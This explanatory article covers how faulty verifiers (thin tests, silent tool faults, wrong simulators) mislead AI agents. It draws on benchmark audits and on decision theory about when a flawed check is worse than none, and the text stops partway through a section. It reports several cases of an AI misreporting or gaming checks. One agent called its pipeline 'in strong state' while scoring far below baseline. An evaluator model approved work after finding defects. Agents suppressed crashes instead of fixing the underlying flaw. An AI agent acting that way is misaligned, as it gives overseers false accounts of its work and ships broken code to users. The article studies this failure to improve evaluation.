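# Misleading verifiers: how false passes, false success reports and wrong simulators make AI agents worse

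## What is a verifier, and how can one mislead an agent?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each action, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The tools may be a file editor, a web browser, a company database or the motors of a robot. People rarely watch every step, so the agent relies on feedback to tell whether a step worked. A *verifier* is anything that supplies this feedback by judging a result or reporting an effect, such as a test suite, a tool's status message, a simulator, a grading program or a second model acting as judge. Verifiers make mistakes, and when one reports success on a failure, the agent may stop too early or build further work on the error. A model in training may also learn to repeat the error.

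### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a user asking for a like button on a web page. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit and runs the tests. Depending on the results, it can hand the work back, repair the edit, or go on to another part of the job. An agent is *grounded* when its next step depends on something outside the model, such as a test result or a database reply.

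A verifier can decide when an agent stops working. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can set a goal such as a minimum score for a page's loading speed and quality. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks whether the page meets the goal. If it doesn't, the model sends the agent back to work, up to a maximum number of turns. This keeps the agent from quitting early, but if the checking model passes a broken page, the agent stops and has no later turn in which it might find the fault.

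### Why outside feedback usually helps

Instead of running tests, an agent could ask its underlying model whether the work looks right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such judgements are. Three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually involve several files. A fresh agent built on the same model then read each proposed code change and estimated the probability that it solved the task. These reviewers could browse the code but not run it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 per cent and the true success rate was 35 per cent. The corresponding figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

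The inflated estimates were also barely higher for successful patches than for failed ones. Given one of each, the reviewers ranked the successful patch higher about 58, 51 and 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Estimates that the models gave before any patch existed were slightly better at separating successes from failures, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. In one case, an agent that could read the task description and the existing code, but not a patch, gave a 45 per cent chance of success and named a setting it could not look up as the main risk. A reviewer that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82 per cent, but the patch failed. When reviewers were told to look for bugs, the share of failed patches that they gave at least a 70 per cent chance of success fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

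No reviewer in that experiment could run tests, so it shows how weak reviewers' unaided opinions were but not how much tests would have helped. An older paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), found that models of its time did not improve their reasoning by reconsidering their own answers. It cited other work in which results from running code, search engines and calculators did help.

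Feedback does not help an agent that does not check it. In one run from *ResearchGym* (2026), an evaluation of agents on AI research tasks, the agent described its pipeline as "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3395 for the baseline it was supposed to beat. The agent made such statements after changing code or launching a job, without first running a sanity check or a comparison.

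An engineer at Anthropic tried the opposite arrangement, with a separate evaluator that clicked through the running application as a user would. The task was to build a video-game maker from a one-sentence request. A single agent built a game maker that looked finished, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The system with the evaluator produced a playable game, but it cost over twenty times as much. It also had a planning agent, so the comparison does not isolate the evaluator's contribution. With a stronger model, the engineer found the evaluator unnecessary on tasks that the model already handled reliably. In early runs, the evaluator identified real defects and then approved the work anyway.

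### How to count a verifier's errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define a verifier as a function V that takes a task and an output and returns 1 to accept the output or 0 to reject it. They also define an ideal verifier V\*, whose verdict is always correct. Developers use V because V\* is often too expensive or impossible to build.

A *false pass* (researchers usually write "false positive") is a wrong result that V accepts, and a *false rejection* ("false negative") is a right result that V refuses. False rejections often happen because the verifier is too strict about form. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters will refuse "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". Anthropic warns developers who test their agents' tools not to use verifiers that reject correct answers over punctuation or phrasing. Which results count as right depends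 on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false pass if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but a correct pass if only the answer mattered.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 30 are right, and an invented verifier returns these verdicts:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier refuses | Total |
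|---|---|---|---|
| **Right result** | 27 | 3 (false rejections) | 30 |
| **Wrong result** | 14 (false passes) | 56 | 70 |

The *true pass rate* is the share of right results that the verifier accepts, here 27 out of 30, or 90 per cent. The *false pass rate* is the share of wrong results that it accepts, here 14 out of 70, or 20 per cent. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table.

Someone who receives the agent's accepted work needs a figure from the first column instead. Of the 41 accepted results, 14 are wrong, which gives a *wrong share of passes* of 34 per cent. This figure depends on the agent as well as on the verifier. If p is the share of the agent's attempts that are right, t the true pass rate and f the false pass rate, then

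wrong share of passes = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp].

The share of passes that are wrong depends on the agent, even when the verifier's false pass rate stays at 20 per cent. With a better agent, one that is right 90 times in 100, the same verifier accepts 81 right results and 2 wrong ones, and the wrong share drops to 2.4 per cent. With an agent that is right only 10 times in 100, it accepts 9 right results and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the accepted work is wrong.

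Published work uses "false positive rate" for both quantities. Egashira and colleagues use it for the false pass rate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, mostly use it for the wrong share of passes, which is why their "false positive rate" differs between models that face identical tests. In an appendix, they call the true pass rate "completeness" and the share of wrong results that the verifier rejects "soundness". In other studies, "precision" is the share of accepted results that are right, and "recall" is the true pass rate. Confusing the false pass rate with the wrong share of passes can lead a reader to misjudge a verifier badly, as the two agents above show.

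The two rates are often combined into a single number, *Youden's J*, which is the true pass rate minus the false pass rate, or 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the table. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0, right and wrong results pass equally often, so a verdict carries no information; below 0, wrong results pass more often than right ones. J treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but for an agent they seldom are. A verifier that accepts 70 per cent of right results and no wrong ones also has a J of 0.7. On the 100 attempts in the table, it would accept 21 results, all of them right, while the other verifier let 14 wrong ones through. It would also reject more right results, but after a false rejection the agent can at least try again.

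### Four faults that produce false passes

The most familiar fault is a test with too few cases. One problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues show one model's solution, which selects the right numbers but converts each to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The benchmark's original tests contain only integers, so the solution passes all of them.

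Other tests cannot fail. A programmer may write a test that calls a function but never checks the returned value, or a script that prints "passed" whatever happened before. Such a verifier passes every result, right or wrong, so its true and false pass rates are both 100 per cent and J is 0. Computer-checked mathematics can have the same fault. The proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. If someone has translated a problem into a statement whose premises contradict one another, any conclusion follows, and a valid proof doesn't show that the intended problem has been solved. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that found vacuous statements among other defects.

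Tools can report an effect that never happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates an agent's claim that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. The booking tool can also make a false claim to the agent, by returning "success" although it wrote nothing to the database. This is a *silent fault*, a tool failure that produces a well-formed, plausible reply with no error message, so the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it. Some evaluations therefore check the outcome directly. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, checks the site's stored data to confirm that an order exists, since a confirmation page alone does not prove it.

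A simulator stands in for the world while an agent practises or plans, and it can get the physics wrong. If a simulated robot can hit a wall, slide along it and keep moving, the simulator will report success on routes where a real robot would get stuck.

These faults occur at different times. A test suite usually checks work that the agent considers finished, whereas a tool reply or a simulated movement comes mid-task, and every later step may depend on it.

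### Random and systematic error

The rates in the table don't show which wrong results pass. Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's errors *random* if all correct results are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong results are equally likely to be accepted, whatever the task or output. Errors are *systematic* if they depend on what the output contains.

They built both kinds of error into verifiers for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. A verifier with random error accepts a fixed proportion of wrong answers, whatever they are. A second accepts any wrong answer close enough to the true one. With a tolerance of one per cent, for example, it always accepts 79.6 but rejects 85. A third accepts any answer that contains a particular word, such as "Certainly".

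All four faults described above are systematic. The tests for positive numbers, for example, will accept the integer conversion every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) criticizes much of the research on unreliable verifiers for injecting random corruption, because the errors of a real test suite persist and are specific to particular tasks.

Repeating a check can reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If a verifier has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing a wrong result on each run, requiring two passes in a row cuts the false pass rate to 4 per cent. If the error is systematic, the second run returns the same verdict as the first.

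When a verifier's errors are systematic, its false pass rate depends on which mistakes the agent makes, whereas random errors occur at the same rate whatever the agent does. For example, the integer-only tests cause no false passes for an agent that never converts decimals, but a great many for one that always does. A published false pass rate therefore describes the verifier together with the sample of outputs used to measure it, and it can change when the agent changes.

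### One verifier, several uses

Developers can use the same test suite to decide when an agent should stop, to select one result from a batch of attempts, or to provide error messages that the agent uses to revise its work. In each case, a false pass affects the current task but does not change the model.

During training, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the verdicts of an automatic verifier to adjust a language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the name comes from a training recipe called Tülu 3, the model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. The model being trained writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. In the common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training program then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its reward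 minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one answer in a group of four passes, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Because the calculation uses only the verifier's verdicts, training reinforces a false pass as strongly as a correct solution and discourages any correct answer in that group that the verifier rejected. If all four answers pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

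Finally, developers use verifiers to measure how good an agent is or whether training improved it. If they evaluate the agent with the same tests that guided it, each false pass also counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues avoided this by grading accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests, and they note that they would otherwise have missed the errors they found.

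## How often do real tests accept wrong work?

To audit a test suite, researchers take work it has already graded and judge it again by a stricter standard. In three audits published in 2026, roughly a third to a half of the AI-written code that passed the first check failed the second. Two audits by OpenAI looked mostly at failures and found many tests that reject correct solutions. The same benchmark can therefore overstate an agent's ability on some tasks and understate it on others.

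### Empty checks and thin test suites

Engineers who verify computer hardware encountered this problem decades ago. They use a *model checker*, a program that works through the states a design can reach and reports whether a stated property always holds. Suppose the property is that every request for memory eventually gets a reply. If a setup mistake prevents any requests from occurring, the property still holds, and the model checker reports a pass without examining any replies. Engineers call this a *vacuous* pass. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's environment.

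The 20 per cent figure summarises working experience rather than a controlled count. It is the share of checks that constrained nothing, which differs from a false pass rate because a design that passes such a check may still be right. Later authors also made weaker claims than "always". Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, write that vacuous passes "often signal problems". Ben-David, one of the 1997 authors, and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that engineers find many of the warnings highly informative but see others as meaningless.

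Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous passes. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the programs that run agents, no equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that usually decide whether an agent's work is finished.

The usual problem with programming benchmarks was that their tests covered too little. For *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote a program that generated about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval. A reference solution supplied the correct output for each new input, so no human had to judge the results. When they regraded programs from 26 models on the larger suite, HumanEval+, pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29 per cent, depending on how many attempts each model had. They also built MBPP+, a similar suite for another collection of short Python exercises. Stroebl and colleagues later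 used both suites as their hidden tests.

Newer benchmarks have superseded these exercises, and many of the problems have been on the internet for years. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models did far better on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones.

### Tests that refuse correct work

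Much of the recent auditing concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code from before a developer dealt with it. The tests come from the developer's change, and the agent never sees them. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the fix has not broken anything else. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI dropped those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

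That screening missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of the developer's own solution that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

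One task is to add support for type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds, to a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer wrote but the task description doesn't mention. A solution that reads the hints correctly without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check its behavior. In another task, the developer's change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

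These are false rejections, and the 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which o3 often failed. The 82 tasks found to be flawed make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on many models, has estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set is flawed, which is too low if OpenAI's engineers are right.

Neither number measures how often the tests accept wrong work. OpenAI's sample was also poorly suited to measuring this. If a task's test accepts wrong solutions, o3 would tend to pass every time, and the task would stay out of the sample.

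OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the tests, the models' attempts and records of how those attempts failed, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken overall.

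Only a small part of that 30 per cent concerns false passes. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault engineers named most often was that the tests check too little. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1 per cent. The other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, which can all make a sensible solution fail. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

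The figures for shallow tests may be too low, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure for the filter to detect. They also measure the share of tasks with shallow tests, not the share of wrong solutions that pass. A shallow test still rejects some wrong solutions, so having shallow tests in 9.4 per cent of tasks does not mean a benchmark has a false pass rate of 9.4 per cent.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set. The audit classed 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable because either the task was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. It is hard to tell why the two audits differ because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks.

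The faults in SWE-bench Pro also affect the experiment on overconfidence by Kaddour and colleagues, which used 100 of its tasks. Some patches counted as failures may have been correct, but the main result probably still holds. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and every rejected patch for those tasks was correct, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would rise from 35 per cent to at most 65 per cent, which is still below its average estimate of 73 per cent.

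### What project maintainers would accept

Finding false passes requires examining work that passed. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers review 296 patches by five AI models. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes enter a project, and these four work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

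The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Before this adjustment, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the tests, depending on the model. After it, they would still reject roughly half.

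Whether all these refusals count as false passes depends on what the tests were for. The maintainers' main reason for each refusal was that the patch did not properly fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. A patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks other code is a false pass for anyone who wants working software, while one that works but ignores the project's conventions is a false pass only for someone who wants to merge it as is.

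The balance between these faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without doing what the issue asked. The main change with Claude 4 Opus was that fewer patches failed the tests and more failed on code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models in that respect. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. A substantial share of passing patches therefore did not work, though maintainers refused a larger share.

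Maintainers are an imperfect standard, as the 68 per cent shows. On average, they rated the human patches about 90 per cent of the way to being ready, so many of their objections must have been about finishing touches. METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally fussy about AI patches. The baseline rests on only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. METR also tried a more lenient rule, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being ready. The models' scores were again about half of what the tests gave them, so fussiness over final details cannot fully explain the gap.

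The reviews differed from normal practice in other ways. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. They may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. The models had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and it does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

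The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The apparent conflict with the 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit may arise because METR did not pick these patches at random, and because a patch can be wrong even when the test that rejected it was unfair.

Forecasts that rely on these scores depend heavily on who or what judges the work. METR estimated the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 50 minutes when tests judged the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR is confident that the tests overstate the length by a lot, but is less sure of the exact numbers because the benchmark covers too narrow a range of task lengths.

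### A patch that stops the crash and leaves the flaw

The check on a security bug repair is often weaker than SWE-bench's tests. A report of such a bug may include a *proof of concept*, an input that makes the program crash. Several benchmarks accept a repair if that one input no longer causes a crash. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) works through a case in which this check is not enough.

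The bug was in PHP, a programming language used mostly for websites. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of values between two ends, so `range(1, 4)` gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The ends can be numbers or strings of text. The function checked which it had received by adding the numeric codes that PHP uses for the types of the two arguments. If the total was high enough, it treated both as strings. The total was high enough for `range(9.9, [])`, where the second argument is an empty array, although neither argument is a string. The function then tried to read text that was not there, and PHP crashed.

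PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch would keep the sum and add a check just before the function reads the text, raising an error if either argument is not a string. This patch stops the crash on the reported input and passes PHP's existing tests, but the faulty sum remains. PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')`, convert the text "0" into a number and return a list of numbers. Under the defensive patch, this call produces an error instead. The defensive patch therefore fails a test that the developers added for this call when they fixed the bug, while their own patch passes it.

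Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, collected 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they had the input that caused the crash and the tests that the developers added with their fix. They ran an agent on three different Claude models, giving it the bug reports and instructions for building and testing each project, but not the crashing input. A patch passed the crash check if the input caused no crash in ten runs. The table treats a patch as correct only if it passes the developers' tests, and the two percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts.

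| Model | Patches that stop the crash | Of these, patches that fail the developers' tests | Wrong share of passes | False pass rate of the crash check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 38 | 44% | 60% (38 of 63 wrong patches) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 41 | 43% | 71% (41 of 58) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33 | 33% | 75% (33 of 44) |

The newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped 90 per cent of the crashes and passed the developers' tests on 61 per cent of the bugs. It had the lowest wrong share of passes of the three models because more of its patches were right. But its false pass rate was higher than Sonnet 4.0's, as the crash check missed three in four of its wrong repairs, compared with three in five of Sonnet 4.0's. Each model had only one run, so differences of this size could be chance. The projects' older tests would have been little help, since every model passed them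 on about 95 per cent of the bugs or more.

*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Maryland, reports similar results for C and C++. Across 11 agents, checking only whether the crash still occurred inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that ratio, about 45 per cent of the accepted repairs would be wrong. The agents often suppressed the crash by editing a function that was running when it happened, without finding the cause.

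Developers' tests can be wrong too, and Le and colleagues admit that some of these tests may be incomplete or too narrow. The tests in SWE-bench come from the same kind of source, and OpenAI's engineers found many of them too strict. Some of the 33 patches that Opus 4.7 supposedly got wrong may therefore be acceptable.

An evaluation program can also reject correct work before running the tests. In one case, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework written in Go, and updated the project's test file to cover the repair. The developers' new test changed the same lines of that file, so the evaluation program could not insert it and recorded a failure. In one full run, such conflicts occurred in about 32 per cent of cases. Le and colleagues avoid them by restoring the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

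### Why the rates do not carry over

Each of these rates depends on who made the final judgement. Le and colleagues count a patch as right if it passes the developers' tests. METR started with patches that had passed such tests, and its maintainers rejected about half of them even after the adjustment. If maintainers had reviewed the 68 Opus 4.7 patches that passed the developers' tests, they might well have rejected some.

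The rates also vary between projects and languages within a single audit. In METR's study, the models' adjusted scores fell by 18 percentage points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest when maintainers judged the work instead of the tests. Different people reviewed each project, so part of the variation may reflect how strict they were. In the Northwestern study, which always used the developers' tests as the standard, 61 per cent of Sonnet 4.0's passes were wrong in C and C++, 40 per cent in Go and 33 per cent in Rust.

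The share of passes that are wrong also depends on what the agent knows. Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs again and showed it the short program that triggers each crash. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. With the same model, bugs and check, the share of passes that were wrong rose from 40 to about 49 per cent.

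Knowledge from training can change the rate of false rejections. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. One task's tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had introduced this parameter around the version used in the task. A model without that knowledge from training could write an equally good fix and fail. Some agents also look up the published fix while they work, so their scores do not reflect their own ability to repair the code.

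Auditors also choose which tasks to study, and few choose them at random. Le and colleagues could use only bugs whose developers had added a test with the fix, which probably favours well-maintained projects. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* picked six security flaws that needed changes in several places, and 53.9 per cent of the AI-written patches left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. That figure covers all the patches, whether or not they would have passed a test, so it can't be compared with the 33 per cent for Opus 4.7.

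Finally, the agents in the SWE-bench audits never saw the tests used to grade them. A programming agent at work can often run the project's tests and keep editing until they pass. The share of its accepted work that is wrong may be quite different, even if the tests are the same.

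## When is a misleading check worse than no check?

A test suite that passes some wrong work can still be useful because it catches other mistakes. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how the agent responds to a pass and on what would have happened without the tests. A theorem in decision theory shows that looking at a free signal, such as a test result, cannot lower the result an agent should expect if the agent knows how reliable the signal is and draws the right conclusions from it.

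### Why free information should not hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this theorem in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved much the same result in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

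Suppose an agent must either deliver a piece of work or hold it back. Without running the tests, it must make the same choice whether they would have passed or failed. If it runs them, it can base its choice on the result, or ignore the result and choose as it would have before. Running the tests therefore gives it more options without removing any.

In Good's general version, the agent chooses among several acts, and the worth of each depends on which of several hypotheses is true. Write u<sub>ij</sub> for the worth of act j if hypothesis H<sub>i</sub> is true, and E<sub>k</sub> for the possible outcomes of the observation. Then

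Σ<sub>k</sub> P(E<sub>k</sub>) · max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> P(H<sub>i</sub> | E<sub>k</sub>) u<sub>ij</sub> ≥ max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> P(H<sub>i</sub>) u<sub>ij</sub>.

On the left, the agent sees the outcome, revises its probabilities and takes the best act for that outcome. On the right, it takes the single act that is best on average over all outcomes. Choosing the best act separately for each outcome must do at least as well on average as using one act for all of them. If the same act is best whatever the outcome, the two sides are equal, so the observation neither helps nor harms.

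The signal does not have to be reliable. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives the example of a free tip on a horse race. The listener may doubt the tipster, as long as she has a view of how likely the horse is to win if he forecasts a win and if he forecasts a loss. If neither forecast should change her bet, she ignores him.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the mathematician David Blackwell asked when one signal is better than another. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one signal is at least as informative as another if every agent that updates correctly can do at least as well with the first, whatever the decision. This is true exactly when someone could produce the second signal from the first by adding randomness. Having no check ranks last, because anyone who has a check can ignore it.

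The proof assumes that making the observation takes no money or time, forgoes no other opportunities, and doesn't affect the facts on which success depends. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability, and then acts on the result. Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to uncertain evidence.

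Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful reasoner can end up worse off by looking. In their example, an unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one step either way. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, she should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the even bet and loses. The same thing happens at every other position. The example works only if she cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave her, which some philosophers dispute. An agent that reads "pass" or "fail" knows which word it has read, so this problem matters little for simple verifiers. A more relevant failure is taking a signal at face value, which is on a list that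 Ahmed and Salow take from the economist John Geanakoplos.

### A pass that is not worth acting on

Suppose an agent gets 30 per cent of its tasks right. Its verifier accepts all the right results and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Shipping a right result is worth 1, shipping a wrong one is worth −4, and holding a result back is worth 0.

In 100 tasks, the verifier accepts 30 right results and 14 wrong ones, so about 68 per cent of the results it accepts are right. Shipping all 44 gains 30 (1 for each right result) and loses 56 (4 for each wrong one), a net loss of 26, or 0.26 per task.

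An agent that understood these figures would not ship anything. If q is the probability that a result is right, shipping it is worth q − 4(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 80 per cent. A pass raises the probability from 30 to only 68 per cent, and a refusal lowers it to zero, so the agent should hold back in both cases. Holding back yields 0, the same as without the verifier. The loss of 0.26 comes from the rule of shipping whatever passes, so the example does not contradict Good's theorem. But the verifier has no value here because it never changes the agent's decision, and if running it uses any resources, the agent would do better without it.

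To find the break-even point, let p, t and f again stand for the share of attempts that are right, the true pass rate and the false pass rate. Let b be the benefit of shipping a right result and c the cost of shipping a wrong one. Shipping every pass is worth

ptb − (1 − p)fc

per task, which is positive only if

f < ptb / [(1 − p)c].

With the figures above, the limit is 0.30 / (0.70 × 4), or about 10.7 per cent. A verifier that accepted 5 per cent of wrong results would produce a gain of 0.16 per task instead of a loss.

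The limit varies greatly with the penalty for an error. If the penalty were 1, the agent could ship every pass from a verifier that accepted up to 43 per cent of wrong results. If it were 20, the limit would be about 2 per cent. The agent's success rate also matters. An agent that was right half the time would gain 0.10 per task from the original verifier, even with a penalty of 4.

Good's theorem holds for any set of values, including those on which some errors do more harm than others. The difference in harm matters when an agent follows a fixed rule that ignores it, such as shipping everything that passes the check.

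The same condition, without the false pass rate, is that there must be more than c/b right passes for each wrong one. Of Claude Opus 4.7's security patches, 68 right ones and 33 wrong ones passed the crash check. Shipping them all would do more good than harm only if a wrong patch did less than about twice as much harm as a right one did good. A wrong patch that hides an open security flaw could easily do more harm than that.

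### Worse than what?

Programmers sometimes say that a bad test is worse than none. In the example, whether that is true depends on what "none" means. The table compares shipping every result that passes, which is worth −0.26 per task, with three alternatives. The reviewer in the last row is hypothetical and accepts all the right results and 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

| What happens without the verifier | Value per task | Effect of shipping every pass instead |
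|---|---|---|
| The agent ships nothing | 0 | Loses 0.26 |
| The agent ships everything | −2.50 | Gains 2.24 |
| A reviewer decides what to ship | +0.02 | Loses 0.28 |

The verifier is better than no check if the agent would otherwise have shipped all its work, because it stops 56 of the 70 errors. It is worse than no check if the agent would otherwise have held the work back. For example, an agent that normally passes difficult tasks to a person may start to handle them alone because a test is available.

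Even a script that always prints "passed" is no worse than shipping everything unchecked, since both lose 2.50 per task. But the script does a great deal of harm if it leads someone to ship work they would otherwise have held back.

A verifier can be worse than blind shipping if it refuses too much good work. This happens when the right work it refuses is worth more than the errors it stops would have cost:

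(1 − t)pb > (1 − f)(1 − p)c.

Suppose an agent doing low-risk work is right 90 per cent of the time, and a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Shipping everything is worth 0.80 per task. A verifier that accepts 80 per cent of right results and 20 per cent of wrong ones reduces this to 0.70, although its J is a respectable 0.6. Of the results it rejects, 69 per cent are right, so an agent that knew the verifier's error rates would ship those too. The verifier does less damage if the agent can easily fix or resubmit rejected work, which this calculation ignores. Even so, the false rejections that OpenAI found in its audits could make a test suite a poor filter for a strong agent doing such work.

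In the third row of the table, the verifier replaces a better check, and Blackwell's theorem shows why this cannot help. Someone could imitate the verifier by taking the reviewer's verdicts and changing one refusal in nine, at random, to a pass, so the verifier provides no information beyond the reviewer's. In practice, a test suite and a reviewer usually catch different mistakes, so which one is better depends on the decision.

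### Trusting a pass too much

An agent that treats every pass as proof overestimates the verifier. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) show that this can be much more dangerous than underestimating it. In their model, an opponent knows how the agent revises its beliefs, but not which signal the agent has received. The opponent chooses which acts to offer the agent and the payoff of each.

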